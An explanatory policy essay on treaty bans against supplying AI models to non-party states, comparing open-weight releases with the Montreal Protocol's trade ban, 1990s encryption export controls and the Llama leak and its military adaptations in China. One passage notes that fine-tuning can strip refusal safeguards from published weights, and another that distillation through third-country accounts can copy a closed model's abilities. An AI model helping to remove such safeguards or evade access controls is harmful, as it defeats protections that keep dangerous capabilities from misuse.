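# Open-Weight AI Releases and Treaty Limits on Supplying AI Models to Non-Party States

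## How a trade ban on non-parties works, and why published weights escape it

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight AI model, which are the numbers set during training, and run the model with enough hardware. Companies in the United States, China and Europe publish such models. These releases affect a proposal for governing advanced AI under which states that accept common limits on the technology would refuse to supply AI models to states outside the agreement. The refusal would give outsiders a reason to join and slow the spread of dangerous abilities to places where the limits do not apply. The precedent is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and restricts trade in them with non-members.

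Parties are states that have joined a treaty; non-parties are all other states. The parties to an AI treaty and the firms under their jurisdiction would form a coalition. Denial means withholding a model, or access to it, from non-parties. Drafts of AI treaties exist, but no AI treaty requiring denial is in force. Experience with denial so far comes from individual governments and firms, through export controls, license terms and decisions to publish or withhold models. These cases are only partial tests of a treaty ban, because a national export rule, for example, can show whether denial is practicable but, without an offer of membership, cannot show whether denial would lead states to join a treaty.

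### Free-riding and the answer in Article 4

Free-riding is benefiting from a common effort without contributing to it. Treaties that protect something shared by the whole world are prone to it, because every country benefits whether or not it contributes. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* explains that a state can free-ride by not signing, or by signing and then breaking its promises.

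Suppose that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals costs a country 10 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of 190 countries, itself included. The total benefit is 190, but the country that makes the cut loses 9. Every country faces the same costs and benefits, so none acts alone. In his 1999 paper *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett treats this as a version of the Prisoners' Dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a bad result for all. He also points out that no third party can enforce a bargain between states.

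Now suppose that the treaty also bans trade with non-parties, and that trade with each party is worth 0.1 to an outsider. With 50 parties, an outsider loses 5 but is still better off staying out. With 150 parties, it loses 15 and is better off joining, even after giving up its trade with the 39 states that remain outside. Barrett makes the general point that once non-signatories face sanctions, each state prefers to take part if enough others do.

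Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol put such a ban into law. The current text, published by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) as *Article 4*, required each party to ban imports of a first group of chemicals from any non-party as of 1 January 1990, and exports to any non-party as of 1 January 1993. The group includes chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Further paragraphs extend both bans to other chemicals. Together, the bans meant that a non-party could not buy CFCs from parties or sell them any CFCs it made.

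The article also required parties to draw up a list of products containing CFCs and, unless they objected to it, stop importing those products from non-parties. They also had to study whether to extend the ban to products made with CFCs but not containing them. Experts judged this extension impracticable, and the parties never adopted it (Barrett 2008, *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*). An AI agreement would face the same difficulty. An inspector might find out which model runs inside an app, but would find it much harder to show that someone wrote a piece of software with a forbidden model's help.

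Paragraph 8 lets parties trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that it fully complies with the treaty's control measures and it has submitted the data to prove this. This exempts states that do their share without signing, so the ban penalizes free-riding. Barrett argued in 1999 that only sanctions of this kind could be acceptable, since some countries damage the environment without having any interest in protecting it. He thought the Protocol's payments to developing countries also helped make the threat of sanctions fair. By July 2007 richer countries had paid $2.27 billion into the fund for these payments.

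Threats to cut off trade are often empty, because a state that carries them out also harms itself. Barrett argues that Montreal's threat was believable because of leakage, the movement of production to countries outside a treaty when those inside cut back. A party that had closed its own CFC plants would gain nothing if the same plants opened in a country outside the treaty, so it had its own reason to carry out the ban. Barrett wrote in 2008 that the parties had never imposed the trade restrictions, and that the threat alone had changed behaviour.

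That record is good evidence that the ban worked as a deterrent. It is much weaker evidence of how well the ban would have cut off supplies to a determined outsider, because the parties never had to try. The ban was also not the only cause of the treaty's success. Barrett calls it the main incentive to join and comply, but he also says the starting conditions were unusually favourable, partly because the firms that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the danger was easy to explain and that for most countries the benefits of acting exceeded the costs. An AI agreement might have few of these advantages.

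*Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* (Shepherd, 2014) lists the conventions on endangered species and on hazardous waste as two more treaties that, like the Montreal Protocol, restrict trade with non-parties. All three deal with things that someone has to ship.

### The chemical and the technology for making it

Article 4 bans exports of the controlled substances to non-parties, but it is less strict about the technology to produce or use them. Each party only "undertakes to the fullest practicable extent to discourage" exports of that technology to non-parties. The 1987 wording, in the first version of UNEP's *Article 4*, was no stricter, providing that each party "shall discourage" such exports. Both versions also bar parties from giving new subsidies, credits, guarantees or insurance for exporting plants, equipment or technology that would help a non-party make the chemicals. Both exempt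 technology for recycling the chemicals, destroying them or developing substitutes. A private firm that wanted to sell know-how to a non-party without public money therefore faced only discouragement from its government.

Model weights resemble both the chemicals covered by a trade ban and the technology for making them. Like a drum of CFCs, a weights file is a finished product that the recipient can use without learning how it was made. But refrigerators leak and spray cans run out, so users of CFCs need new supplies, and a ban causes shortages as stocks fall. A weights file does not run down with use, and its holder can make as many copies as it has room to store. As with the technology, a state that obtains the weights once no longer depends on the supplier. Weights can be more useful to the recipient than blueprints for a CFC plant, because the plant still has to be built, while the weights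 are already the result of training, the most expensive step in making a model.

Weights are more like technology than chemicals in the respect that matters for denial, because the supplier keeps no hold over the recipient after delivery. Citing Article 4 as the precedent for a ban on supplying weights therefore means taking its strictest rule, written for a consumable good, and applying it to something closer to technology, whose supply the parties agreed only to discourage. A strict rule is still possible, but the Montreal Protocol's success with chemicals is weak evidence that the same rule would work for weights.

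### What the parties gave up themselves

Besides its ban on trade with non-parties, the Protocol restricted the parties' own industries. Under the current text of UNEP's *Article 2A*, each party first had to hold its consumption of the main CFCs to the 1986 level, then cut it to 25 per cent of that level from 1994 and to zero from 1996. Production limits followed the same schedule. Exceptions covered uses the parties agreed were essential and the basic needs of developing countries. Developing countries also had easier limits at first, but, as Barrett notes, rich and poor countries were to reach the same end point.

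An accounting rule linked the two halves. UNEP's *Article 3* defines a party's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports, but from 1 January 1993 exports to non-parties can no longer be subtracted. Suppose a party makes 100 tonnes of CFC and imports none. If it sells 30 tonnes to another party, its counted consumption is 70 tonnes. If it sells them to a non-party, its counted consumption remains 100 tonnes, and the sale uses up an allowance that its own manufacturers could have had. The original 1987 text of *Article 3* already included this rule. At that time, the outright export ban covered only developing-country parties, so the rule was the main restraint on industrial countries' exports to non-parties.

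The parties were denying outsiders chemicals that were also becoming scarce at home. A chemical firm in a party could not oversupply its home market and let the surplus leak abroad, because its government had capped the total. This scarcity prevented much of the leakage that border inspection alone would otherwise have had to stop. According to the WTO secretariat's chapter *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*, trade in ozone-depleting substances requires import and export licenses.

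A treaty that banned supplying AI models to non-parties but did not limit what firms inside the coalition may publish would copy only the first half of this design.

### Weights, openness and fine-tuning

A modern AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends mainly on a very large set of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, calls these numbers parameters, which include the weights. It explains that the model learns them from data during training and uses them to turn an input into an output. Training begins with pre-training, the stage that takes the most computing power, in which the model learns general patterns from its data. Developers then adapt the model, for example by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on additional data for a particular task or to make it more useful in general. Fine-tuning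 costs far less than training a new model because it starts from a pre-trained one.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own computers, or on those of a cloud company it trusts, and sells access through an app or a programming interface. Customers send text and get text back, but they never receive the weights. The developer of an open-weight model posts the weights online for people to download.

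The term "open-weight" requires only that a model's weights be published. "Open source", as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, also requires essential components such as source code and training data, and terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the model for any purpose, although experts disagree about which components are required. Many releases that their makers call open contain only the weights. Denying a model to non-parties depends on whether its weights are published, because a non-party can use the model without rebuilding it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that users cannot rebuild a model from scratch without the data and code, but that access to the weights lets them repurpose it.

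Fine-tuning also limits how far developers can rely on safeguards built into a model, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that malicious users can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning, and that one stripped copy can then reach many other users. Even ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens safeguards unintentionally. Built-in refusals are therefore a poor substitute for keeping the model from a state, which has the engineers and money to fine-tune it.

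### What changes when a developer publishes

When a firm in a party state keeps a capable model closed, it has to run the model each time users in a non-party state send a query, and its government can order it to stop. Once the firm posts the weights, those users can run the model without the firm, and hardly any of the conditions that made the Montreal Protocol's trade ban workable remain.

The first difference is that an extra copy of a model costs almost nothing. Each tonne of CFC took feedstock, energy and a plant, and counted against a national limit. Training a frontier model is expensive too, but copying the finished file takes only storage and bandwidth. The firm has no reason to ration copies, and supplying an outsider takes nothing from users at home. A rule like that of Article 3, which counted exports to non-parties against the exporter's own allowance, would not work for weights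 because there is no limited quantity to count.

Downloading published weights also involves no customs check or license application. Developers usually post their weights on a public repository. The best known, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025, by Özcan and colleagues' count. A government could order a repository on its territory to block visitors from named countries, but anyone who has the file can post it again elsewhere, and a person in a non-party can download it from a server in a third country where the order does not apply.

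Published weights also have no specified recipient, whereas an export license names a buyer and a treaty ban names a class of states. Tse and colleagues write that developers who release weights can no longer trace how others use them or attribute misuse to its source. Publication would also defeat the purpose of an exception like paragraph 8 of Article 4, which lets parties supply a non-party that has proved its compliance. Compliant and defiant non-parties can get the published file on the same terms, so a non-party would gain no extra access by complying.

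Last, the developer cannot take the file back. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly" after release and calls managing them a shared international interest. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time, but nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, an AI safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models. Z.AI therefore has a commercial interest in playing the problem down, which makes its agreement on this point more credible.

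Because published weights cannot be recalled, treaty parties also lose the ability to restrict access to them later. A trade ban works partly because parties can lift it when a state joins and reimpose it when the state cheats. When Russia threatened not to comply with the Montreal Protocol, the other parties hinted that they might restrict trade, and according to Barrett the hint was enough. A coalition that had published its models could not threaten to withhold them. A state could even join, take what members receive, and leave with the files. In the 190-country calculation, publication pushes the value of what each party can withhold, the 0.1, towards zero, at least for weights, and then no number of parties is large enough to make joining worthwhile.

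Two things limit how much published weights undermine a trade ban. First, a published model weakens the ban only to the extent that it can do what the withheld models do, so a coalition that publishes old models and keeps its best ones closed still has something to withhold. How much it has depends on the open-weight lag, the time between a closed model reaching some capability and an open-weight model matching it. Second, Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so the risk of deliberate misuse at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. This is reassuring about lone criminals, but much less so for a treaty about states, many of which are well resourced.

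### When publication counts as supply

Suppose a treaty clause forbids parties to supply a class of AI models to any non-party, and a firm in a party's territory publishes the weights of a model in that class. If "supply" means a transfer to an identified recipient, the party has not broken the clause, which then restricts only firms that keep their models closed. It would prohibit a firm from selling ten accounts to a ministry in a non-party state but allow it to publish the whole model for anyone to download. To cover published weights, the treaty must either count publication to everyone as supply to non-parties or limit publication through a separate rule.

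Some export-control systems contain a publication exclusion, a rule that removes information from control when it is already public or when someone makes it public. If a treaty's parties enforced its trade ban through such laws, the exclusion would apply to the ban too, unless the treaty's text ruled it out.

Counting publication as supply closes the gap, but it also prohibits everyone in the coalition from openly releasing models in the class as long as a single state stays outside. Every open release would reach that state and so breach the treaty. Although the clause is framed as a trade measure against outsiders, it binds even researchers and small companies that have nothing to do with any non-party. A separate release limit, a rule restricting publication of weights by the coalition's own developers, has much the same effect but makes the restriction explicit. It also lets the parties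 choose a threshold, so they can restrict only the most capable models. It is the nearest counterpart to Article 2A, in which the parties first bound themselves.

Neither solution applies to a developer in a non-party state. If a firm outside the coalition publishes a comparable model, parties and non-parties alike can download it. Parties to the Montreal Protocol could respond to foreign CFCs by refusing to import them. A coalition could similarly forbid its residents to download a foreign model, but other non-parties could still get it. A limit on releases therefore depends on nearly all capable developers being inside the coalition.

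### Weights, hosted access and chips

Besides weights, a coalition can withhold hosted access, meaning the use of a closed model that runs on the provider's computers. It can also withhold chips, the specialised processors needed to train and run large models.

Of all these, hosted access is the most like a consumable chemical, because the user holds nothing durable and each answer is a new delivery that the provider can refuse. Providers can restrict who gets access, watch for abuse and correct faults for all users at once, although Tse and colleagues caution that they see little of what customers do with the answers. They can also refuse non-parties without limiting supply to members. Distillation, the training of a "student" model to imitate the outputs of a stronger one, weakens this control. A non-party that gets access for long enough, perhaps through accounts in a third country, may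 copy part of the model's ability without ever obtaining its weights.

Chips are physical goods that factories make in countable numbers and ship across borders, so licenses and customs checks can work on them as they did on CFCs. But chips last for years, and a ban does not disable those a non-party already owns. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines an agreement among the NATO states and China that caps the computing power for training any one model. In his scenario, a non-signatory that had been far behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap and begins to build a data centre for them. Finke assumes that the signatories have no reliable way to prevent or foresee this. He recommends that they be able to leave the agreement at four months' notice so that they can stay ahead. Four months is about how long the fastest construction of a frontier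 data centre has taken so far.

In that scenario, the outsider trains its own model. An outsider that downloads a finished model skips pre-training, the stage that needs the most chips, and needs hardware only to run the model and perhaps to fine-tune it. A chip ban tight enough to keep a non-party from training a frontier model may therefore still leave it with enough chips to run one that a firm inside the coalition has published.

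## Encryption software in the 1990s: controlling code that anyone could publish

In the 1990s the United States tried to keep foreigners from getting strong encryption software, while letting its own citizens write and use it within the country. These controls are the closest earlier case to a ban on supplying model weights, because an encryption program, like a weights file, is easy to copy and works without further help from its maker.

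Encryption scrambles a message so that only a holder of the right key can read it. Until the end of 1996, the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under its arms regulations. A department official argued that the spread of such products would help foreign intelligence targets hide information vital to American security, in a declaration that appears in the Ninth Circuit appeals court's ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999). The policy restricted exports but did not limit how much encryption American firms could make for the home market, so it had a counterpart to the Montreal Protocol's restrictions on trade with non-parties (Article 4) but not to its limits on production (Article 2A).

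### PGP, the printed book and the weaker export versions

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) and its source code for free in 1991. The program gave anyone with a home computer encryption that, as far as the public knew, no government could break. Other people posted it on the internet, and copies soon reached other countries. Federal investigators looked into whether Zimmermann had exported a munition without a license, but prosecutors dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then PGP had been circulating for more than four years, and a conviction would not have taken it away from anyone who had it.

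The controls also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and a reader abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program. Volunteers in Europe did this with a later version in 1997. The State Department let the engineer Philip Karn export a book containing encryption code but not a disk of the same code, and he sued. The Ninth Circuit noted that the later Commerce Department rules exempted printed code, though the government reserved a right to restrict print that a machine could easily scan.

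Software companies needed export approval, and many got it by making a second version with shorter keys. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try. Netscape's web browser used 128-bit keys in its American edition and 40-bit keys in its international one. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough that in 1995 a French researcher found a key in about eight days using spare time on his institute's computers. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10^26 times as many possible values.

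The weak export versions probably held back strong encryption abroad for some years, because most people use whatever comes with their browser. They did much less to stop foreign governments, or anyone else willing to look for PGP. That would be a poor result for a treaty, because its targets are states. The weak encryption also remained in use after the policy ended. In 2015, researchers showed that an attacker could still make many browsers and websites, including American ones, fall back to export-grade keys.

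### The rule of January 2000

The Commerce Department took over export controls on nonmilitary encryption in December 1996. Its regulations already exempted other published software, and generally still do, but the department did not extend the exemption to encryption. Posting encryption software on the internet counted as an export unless the person posting it took steps to keep foreigners from getting it. For about three years, American law therefore treated publication to everyone as supply to foreigners, as a strict AI treaty would have to do.

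The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) ended the license and review requirements for publicly available encryption source code, provided that its author did not charge a fee or royalty on products that others built with it. The author only had to send the Bureau the code's internet address, or a copy, by the time of posting, which the Bureau estimated would take five minutes.

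The ban on knowingly exporting the code to seven states, including Iran, North Korea and Cuba, stayed in place, but posting the code where anyone could download it did not establish "knowledge" of a prohibited export. A programmer could not knowingly send the code to Tehran but could put it on a website that people in Tehran could read. Publishers of free source code did not have to screen the people who downloaded it, while a firm that offered certain commercial encryption products for download still had to check whether a foreign customer had a government internet address.

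Foreign competition was one pressure on the policy. Companies had told the Bureau of Export Administration that the European Union might let encryption move freely among its members and other named countries, and the Bureau promised to act if this put American exporters at a disadvantage. If one large supplier in a coalition relaxed its controls, firms in the other member countries would probably make the same complaint.

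The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) later freed certain published programs from export controls in object code form, the binary instructions that a computer runs directly. The bureau reasoned that no rule restricted publishing this software and that anyone could download it once it was public.

### Bernstein, Junger and code as speech

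Two professors challenged the controls in court under the First Amendment, the free-speech guarantee in the United States Constitution. One of them, Daniel Bernstein, had devised an encryption method called Snuffle as a doctoral student. The State Department told him he needed a license to "export" the source code, his paper about the method, or his instructions in English.

In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for Daniel Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations, so the code is expression even though it can also make a computer do something. Requiring a license to publish it is therefore a prior restraint, meaning a restriction that stops speech before it happens, and American courts presume such restraints unconstitutional. The encryption rules could not overcome that presumption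 because officials could refuse a license whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, they faced no deadline once a case went to the President, and no court could review the final decision.

The dissenting judge thought source code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and so more like conduct than speech. The majority did not hold that all software is expressive, and it gave no opinion on object code. But it rejected the idea that rules burden speech less if they apply only to exports, because the right at stake was Bernstein's right to speak, not a foreigner's right to hear. Presenting a limit on publication as a trade measure would not by itself exempt an AI treaty clause from the same reasoning.

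Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on the website for his course on computers and the law. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code. The judges compared it to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. But they were more open to regulation than the *Bernstein* majority. They pointed to intermediate scrutiny, which lets the government restrict speech to serve an important interest if the harms are real and the restriction will reduce them directly. National security can outweigh free speech under this test. The judges did not decide whether it did here, and sent the case back for the lower court to consider the new regulations.

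Neither ruling settles much today. The Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear Bernstein's case before a larger panel and withdrew the 1999 opinion. It returned the case to the district court in April 2000, after the regulations changed, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, but the opinion was never reinstated. Lawyers can borrow its reasoning, but no court has to follow it. Junger still binds federal courts in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but only on the point that source code is protected speech. Camp's *Code as Speech* records that Karn's case also went back to a lower court because the law had changed. No appeals court gave a lasting answer on whether the government could have kept its controls.

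### The Wassenaar exclusion for public-domain software

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about forty states that agree on common lists of arms and dual-use goods, which are civilian goods with military uses. Each state applies the lists through its own law. The dual-use part of the *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) opens with general notes, including a General Software Note. The European Union's version of this note, which EU Monitor reproduces, excludes software "in the public domain" from control. In export law, this phrase covers software that its owner has made available without restrictions on passing it on, even if the owner keeps the copyright, so most open-source programs qualify.

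In December 1998 the members tightened their rules on encryption by removing it from the note's mass-market exemption and setting a 64-bit limit for mass-market encryption products instead. The public-domain exclusion stayed, but governments seem to have interpreted it in different ways. The GNU Project, a free-software campaign, cited Finnish officials as saying that nothing would change for public-domain software. It had also heard that a Danish ministry told an administrator to stop offering PGP for download, and that Australia had changed its own list to prohibit exports of free encryption software. The Danish and Australian reports are second-hand but plausible, because the Arrangement leaves members to write and enforce their own rules.

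If the members added model weights to the list and left the note as it is, a developer could exempt a model from control by publishing it. A coalition using this system would have to make an exception to the note for weights, as the United States had done for encryption in its own exclusion for published material. The exception would be easy to draft, but every party would have to adopt and keep it, because anyone could download weights hosted in a single party that applied the ordinary exclusion.

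### Whether model weights are speech

American courts have not settled whether model weights are speech, and Vagle (2026) calls the question unclear in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. The answer matters for a treaty because, under the Supreme Court's decision in Reid v. Covert (1957), an international agreement cannot override constitutional rights.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights work mainly as instructions for a machine. Weights are therefore closer to object code, on which the Bernstein majority gave no opinion. Nobody writes weights line by line or can read them as a programmer reads source code. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* also describes source code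 as far more expressive than weights, and argues that a bill restricting models with hazardous capabilities would survive the deferential review, often intermediate scrutiny, that courts would apply. The legal scholar Peter Salib reaches a similar conclusion by considering model outputs. He argues that outputs are not protected speech, because no protected speaker is communicating, and that the First Amendment gives weaker protection to tools that help people speak or listen.

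On the other side, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024), submitted to a federal agency, argues that the First Amendment constrains how far the government can limit the publication and use of open models. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues from a right to information and a right to editorial control. The right-to-information argument does not depend on anyone reading the weights, because it concerns what people can learn by using them. Both encryption rulings also help this side, because both courts refused to deny code protection on the ground that it had a functional use. However, Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants a case built on the creation, distribution and use of frontier AI, and thinks its supporters must "move beyond" the claim that code is speech.

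The case against protection as speech looks stronger for the weights file itself. Bernstein's code took up fewer than four printed pages and showed other cryptographers how his idea worked, which a file of weights cannot do in the same way. But Bernstein won partly because he submitted statements from cryptographers and programmers about how they used code, and the government offered nothing to rebut them. Researchers who publish weights so that others can examine a model might gather similar evidence.

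Even if weights are speech, a limit on releasing them could survive intermediate scrutiny. The government would have to show that the limit directly reduces a real harm, which is hard for a country acting alone. If a foreign developer already offers a comparable model for download, a ban on American releases does little to restrict access. A treaty that bound nearly all capable developers would leave fewer alternative sources, so the limit would work better and be easier to defend in court.

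Another problem with licensing is that it makes developers ask permission before they publish. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system, whether or not weights turn out to be speech. The Ninth Circuit took its requirements for licensing from an older Supreme Court case on film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time, a court must review the decision promptly, and the government must go to court and prove its case, although judges disagree on whether that last requirement always applies. Officials also need definite criteria. A threshold based on training compute or on named tests of dangerous abilities would leave them much less discretion than the phrase "national security and foreign policy interests" did.

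These protections could be difficult to combine with safety testing. If a deadline passes before evaluators finish and silence counts as permission, the developer can release the model, and nobody can take it back. The government could instead try to block a particular release as an imminent threat to national security, but it would have to prove that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard the panel took from the Pentagon Papers case. That would be hard when the damage depends on what a later user decides to do.

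### How far the comparison holds

One programmer wrote PGP, and a competent mathematician abroad could have written something similar from published papers. Readers cannot rebuild a frontier AI model from a paper alone, because they would also need the chips, data and money to train it. Few companies have these, so a government can identify most of the likely publishers before they release anything, which it could not do for encryption software in the 1990s.

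Exporting a model as a printed book is also impractical. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fill more than 600 million pages at two characters per byte and 3,000 characters per page. This does little to limit distribution, however, because people can now send the file itself over the internet.

PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, while the largest AI models need servers. This is a weaker obstacle than it appears, because users need not own the hardware. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* points out that any company with servers can run published weights and offer them to customers. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that once weights are public, export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The obvious candidates are chips and hosting companies,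 which had no equivalent in the case of encryption, but controlling them is of limited use against a state that already has its own servers.

A coalition therefore has a better chance of preventing publication than the United States had with encryption, but hardly any better chance of containing a model once it is published. The number of possible publishers also rises sharply after a first release, because fine-tuning is cheap and many people can post altered versions of the original. Preventing publication would also depend on China. The Manhattan Institute describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for open-weight AI, so a limit on releases that left China out would miss the companies whose models developers already download most.

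## Llama: a leak, an open release and use by Chinese military researchers

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, is one of the few firms able to train a frontier model, so a limit on releases would have to bind companies like it. From 2023 to 2025 it published the Llama family, which became the best-known open-weight models from the United States. American export rules did not keep people in China from downloading them, so the Llama releases are evidence only about two of Meta's own restraints, both weaker than a supply ban. These were limiting the weights to approved applicants and forbidding military use in the license.

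### The leak of March 2023

Meta announced the first model, then spelled LLaMA, on 24 February 2023. People had to apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. The license prohibited commercial use. According to Vice, access usually went only to approved researchers, government officials and members of civil society.

On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. A torrent lets people download pieces of a large file from one another's computers, so there is no central copy to remove. Meta sent copyright complaints about copies that appeared on websites, but the complaints could not remove files people already had. Meta did not deny the leak to Vice, and it defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

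A treaty might also try to supply weights only to vetted recipients, such as laboratories in member states. If each recipient independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of leaking the file, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 per cent with 20 recipients and more than 99 per cent with 1,000. The 0.5 per cent is invented, but the calculation shows why careful vetting of each applicant does not make a large scheme safe. Hosted access avoids this problem because users never receive the weights.

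### Llama 2 and a billion downloads

In July 2023 Meta ended selective access and let anyone who accepted the license download Llama 2 and use it commercially, although companies with more than 700 million users needed separate permission. The license's acceptable-use policy banned military work and espionage. Llama 3 followed in April 2024. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) quotes Meta's claim that Llama 3.1, released that July, had capabilities to rival the best closed models. If Meta was right, withholding closed models would deny little to anyone with the hardware to run Llama.

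By December 2024, Meta had counted more than 650 million downloads of Llama and its derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning, compressing or merging a published one. It put the number of derivatives on Hugging Face at more than 85,000. In March 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that downloads had passed one billion.

These are Meta's own figures, and the number of downloads can differ widely from the number of users. A company that starts 100 cloud servers, each of which fetches the file, adds 100 downloads, while a ministry that downloads the file once and copies it to 1,000 machines adds one. The total also leaves out copies shared by torrent, and it does not show where the users are, what they do with the model or whether they still run it. Many derivatives are only compressed copies of the same model. The figures do show that the files are too widespread for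 any government to collect. But the size of the total hardly matters for a ban on supplying states, since a state needs only one copy.

### ChatBIT

On 1 November 2024, Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted a Llama model for military use. The article (Pomfret and Pang, 2024, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*) drew on a Chinese journal paper published in June (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*). Two of the paper's six authors worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and the other four at civilian universities. The researchers designed their model, ChatBIT, to answer questions and hold conversations about open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public material such as news reports.

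Zhang and colleagues, who built ChatBIT, report that they used LLaMA-13B, the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's first Llama model. Other accounts differ. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but say that Meta released it in February 2023, five months before Llama 2 came out. Cheung also connects ChatBIT to Llama 2 but cites the paper that introduced the first model. Zhang and colleagues' account is the best evidence, and it means that ChatBIT began with weights that Meta had meant only for approved researchers. The team may have applied for them or used a leaked copy. Either way, ChatBIT is evidence that selective access failed, although it entered the public debate as an argument against open release.

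The researchers collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned the model on them. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, told Reuters that this was a "drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or word fragments, used to train most models. She was comparing fine-tuning data with pre-training data. Meta had already paid for the pre-training, and fine-tuning normally takes far less data. Vicuna-13B, a popular chatbot also made from LLaMA-13B, was fine-tuned on about 70,000 conversations.

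Claims about ChatBIT's performance grew as they were repeated. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model* put it at around 90 per cent of GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023. Pomfret and Pang wrote instead that ChatBIT had outperformed other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. Cheung traces the figure to Vicuna, the model that Zhang and colleagues compared with ChatBIT. Vicuna's developers had claimed that it reached about 90 per cent of the quality of ChatGPT, not of GPT-4, which they used to grade the answers.

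Zhang and colleagues report that ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.4 points on a measure called BLEU and by 1.6 to 3.2 points on three versions of another, ROUGE. Both measures count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so an answer can score well and still get a fact wrong. In one example that Cheung recounts, ChatBIT correctly described the work of the United States Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not. A model fine-tuned on military material is likely to beat a general chatbot of the same size on military questions. The result shows that the fine-tuning worked, but it is weak evidence that an intelligence analyst could rely on the model.

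There is even less evidence of operational use. The researchers did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its capabilities. The researchers wrote that they would explore strategic planning and command decisions "in the future". They also warned that existing language models made up too much information to be used directly for military intelligence, a problem they hoped fine-tuning would reduce.

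### Other Chinese projects and the substitutes for Llama

Other Chinese projects are better evidence about open release, because they used Llama 2, which anyone could download. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defense conglomerate, used it in simulated air combat. Llama 2 chose the overall settings for jamming an enemy's radar, while a second program adjusted the tactics from moment to moment. Cheung reports that the combination raised the simulation's reward score, which measured successful jamming, by about 25 to 31 per cent. A team at the arms maker NORINCO explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises, and police researchers studied using Llama to summarize incident reports and classify events. Because all of this was research or simulation, it shows that Chinese arms makers could get the model and adapt it without Meta's help,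 but not that they gained an advantage in the field.

In *Artificial Eyes*, a study for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) searched patents, procurement records and military publications. She judges it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry have built intelligence tools on both Chinese and foreign models, including Meta's. She thinks they have probably bought such tools too, but that it is unclear how widely the PLA will adopt them in its intelligence work. Haver did not check the technical claims in her sources, and she warns that developers and sellers have reason to exaggerate.

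Her patent evidence also suggests that the PLA depended little on Llama by then. In December 2024 the Academy of Military Science's information centre applied for a patent on a system that writes Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. Geng Guotong, one of ChatBIT's authors, was among the inventors. The application mentions Llama alongside BLOOM, an open-weight model from an international research project, and three Chinese families of models. Another NORINCO institute based its design for a military intelligence model on ChatGLM, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. Haver also thinks it very likely that the PLA rapidly adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in early 2025. Even if Meta could have recalled every copy of Llama at that point, these researchers could have used other models.

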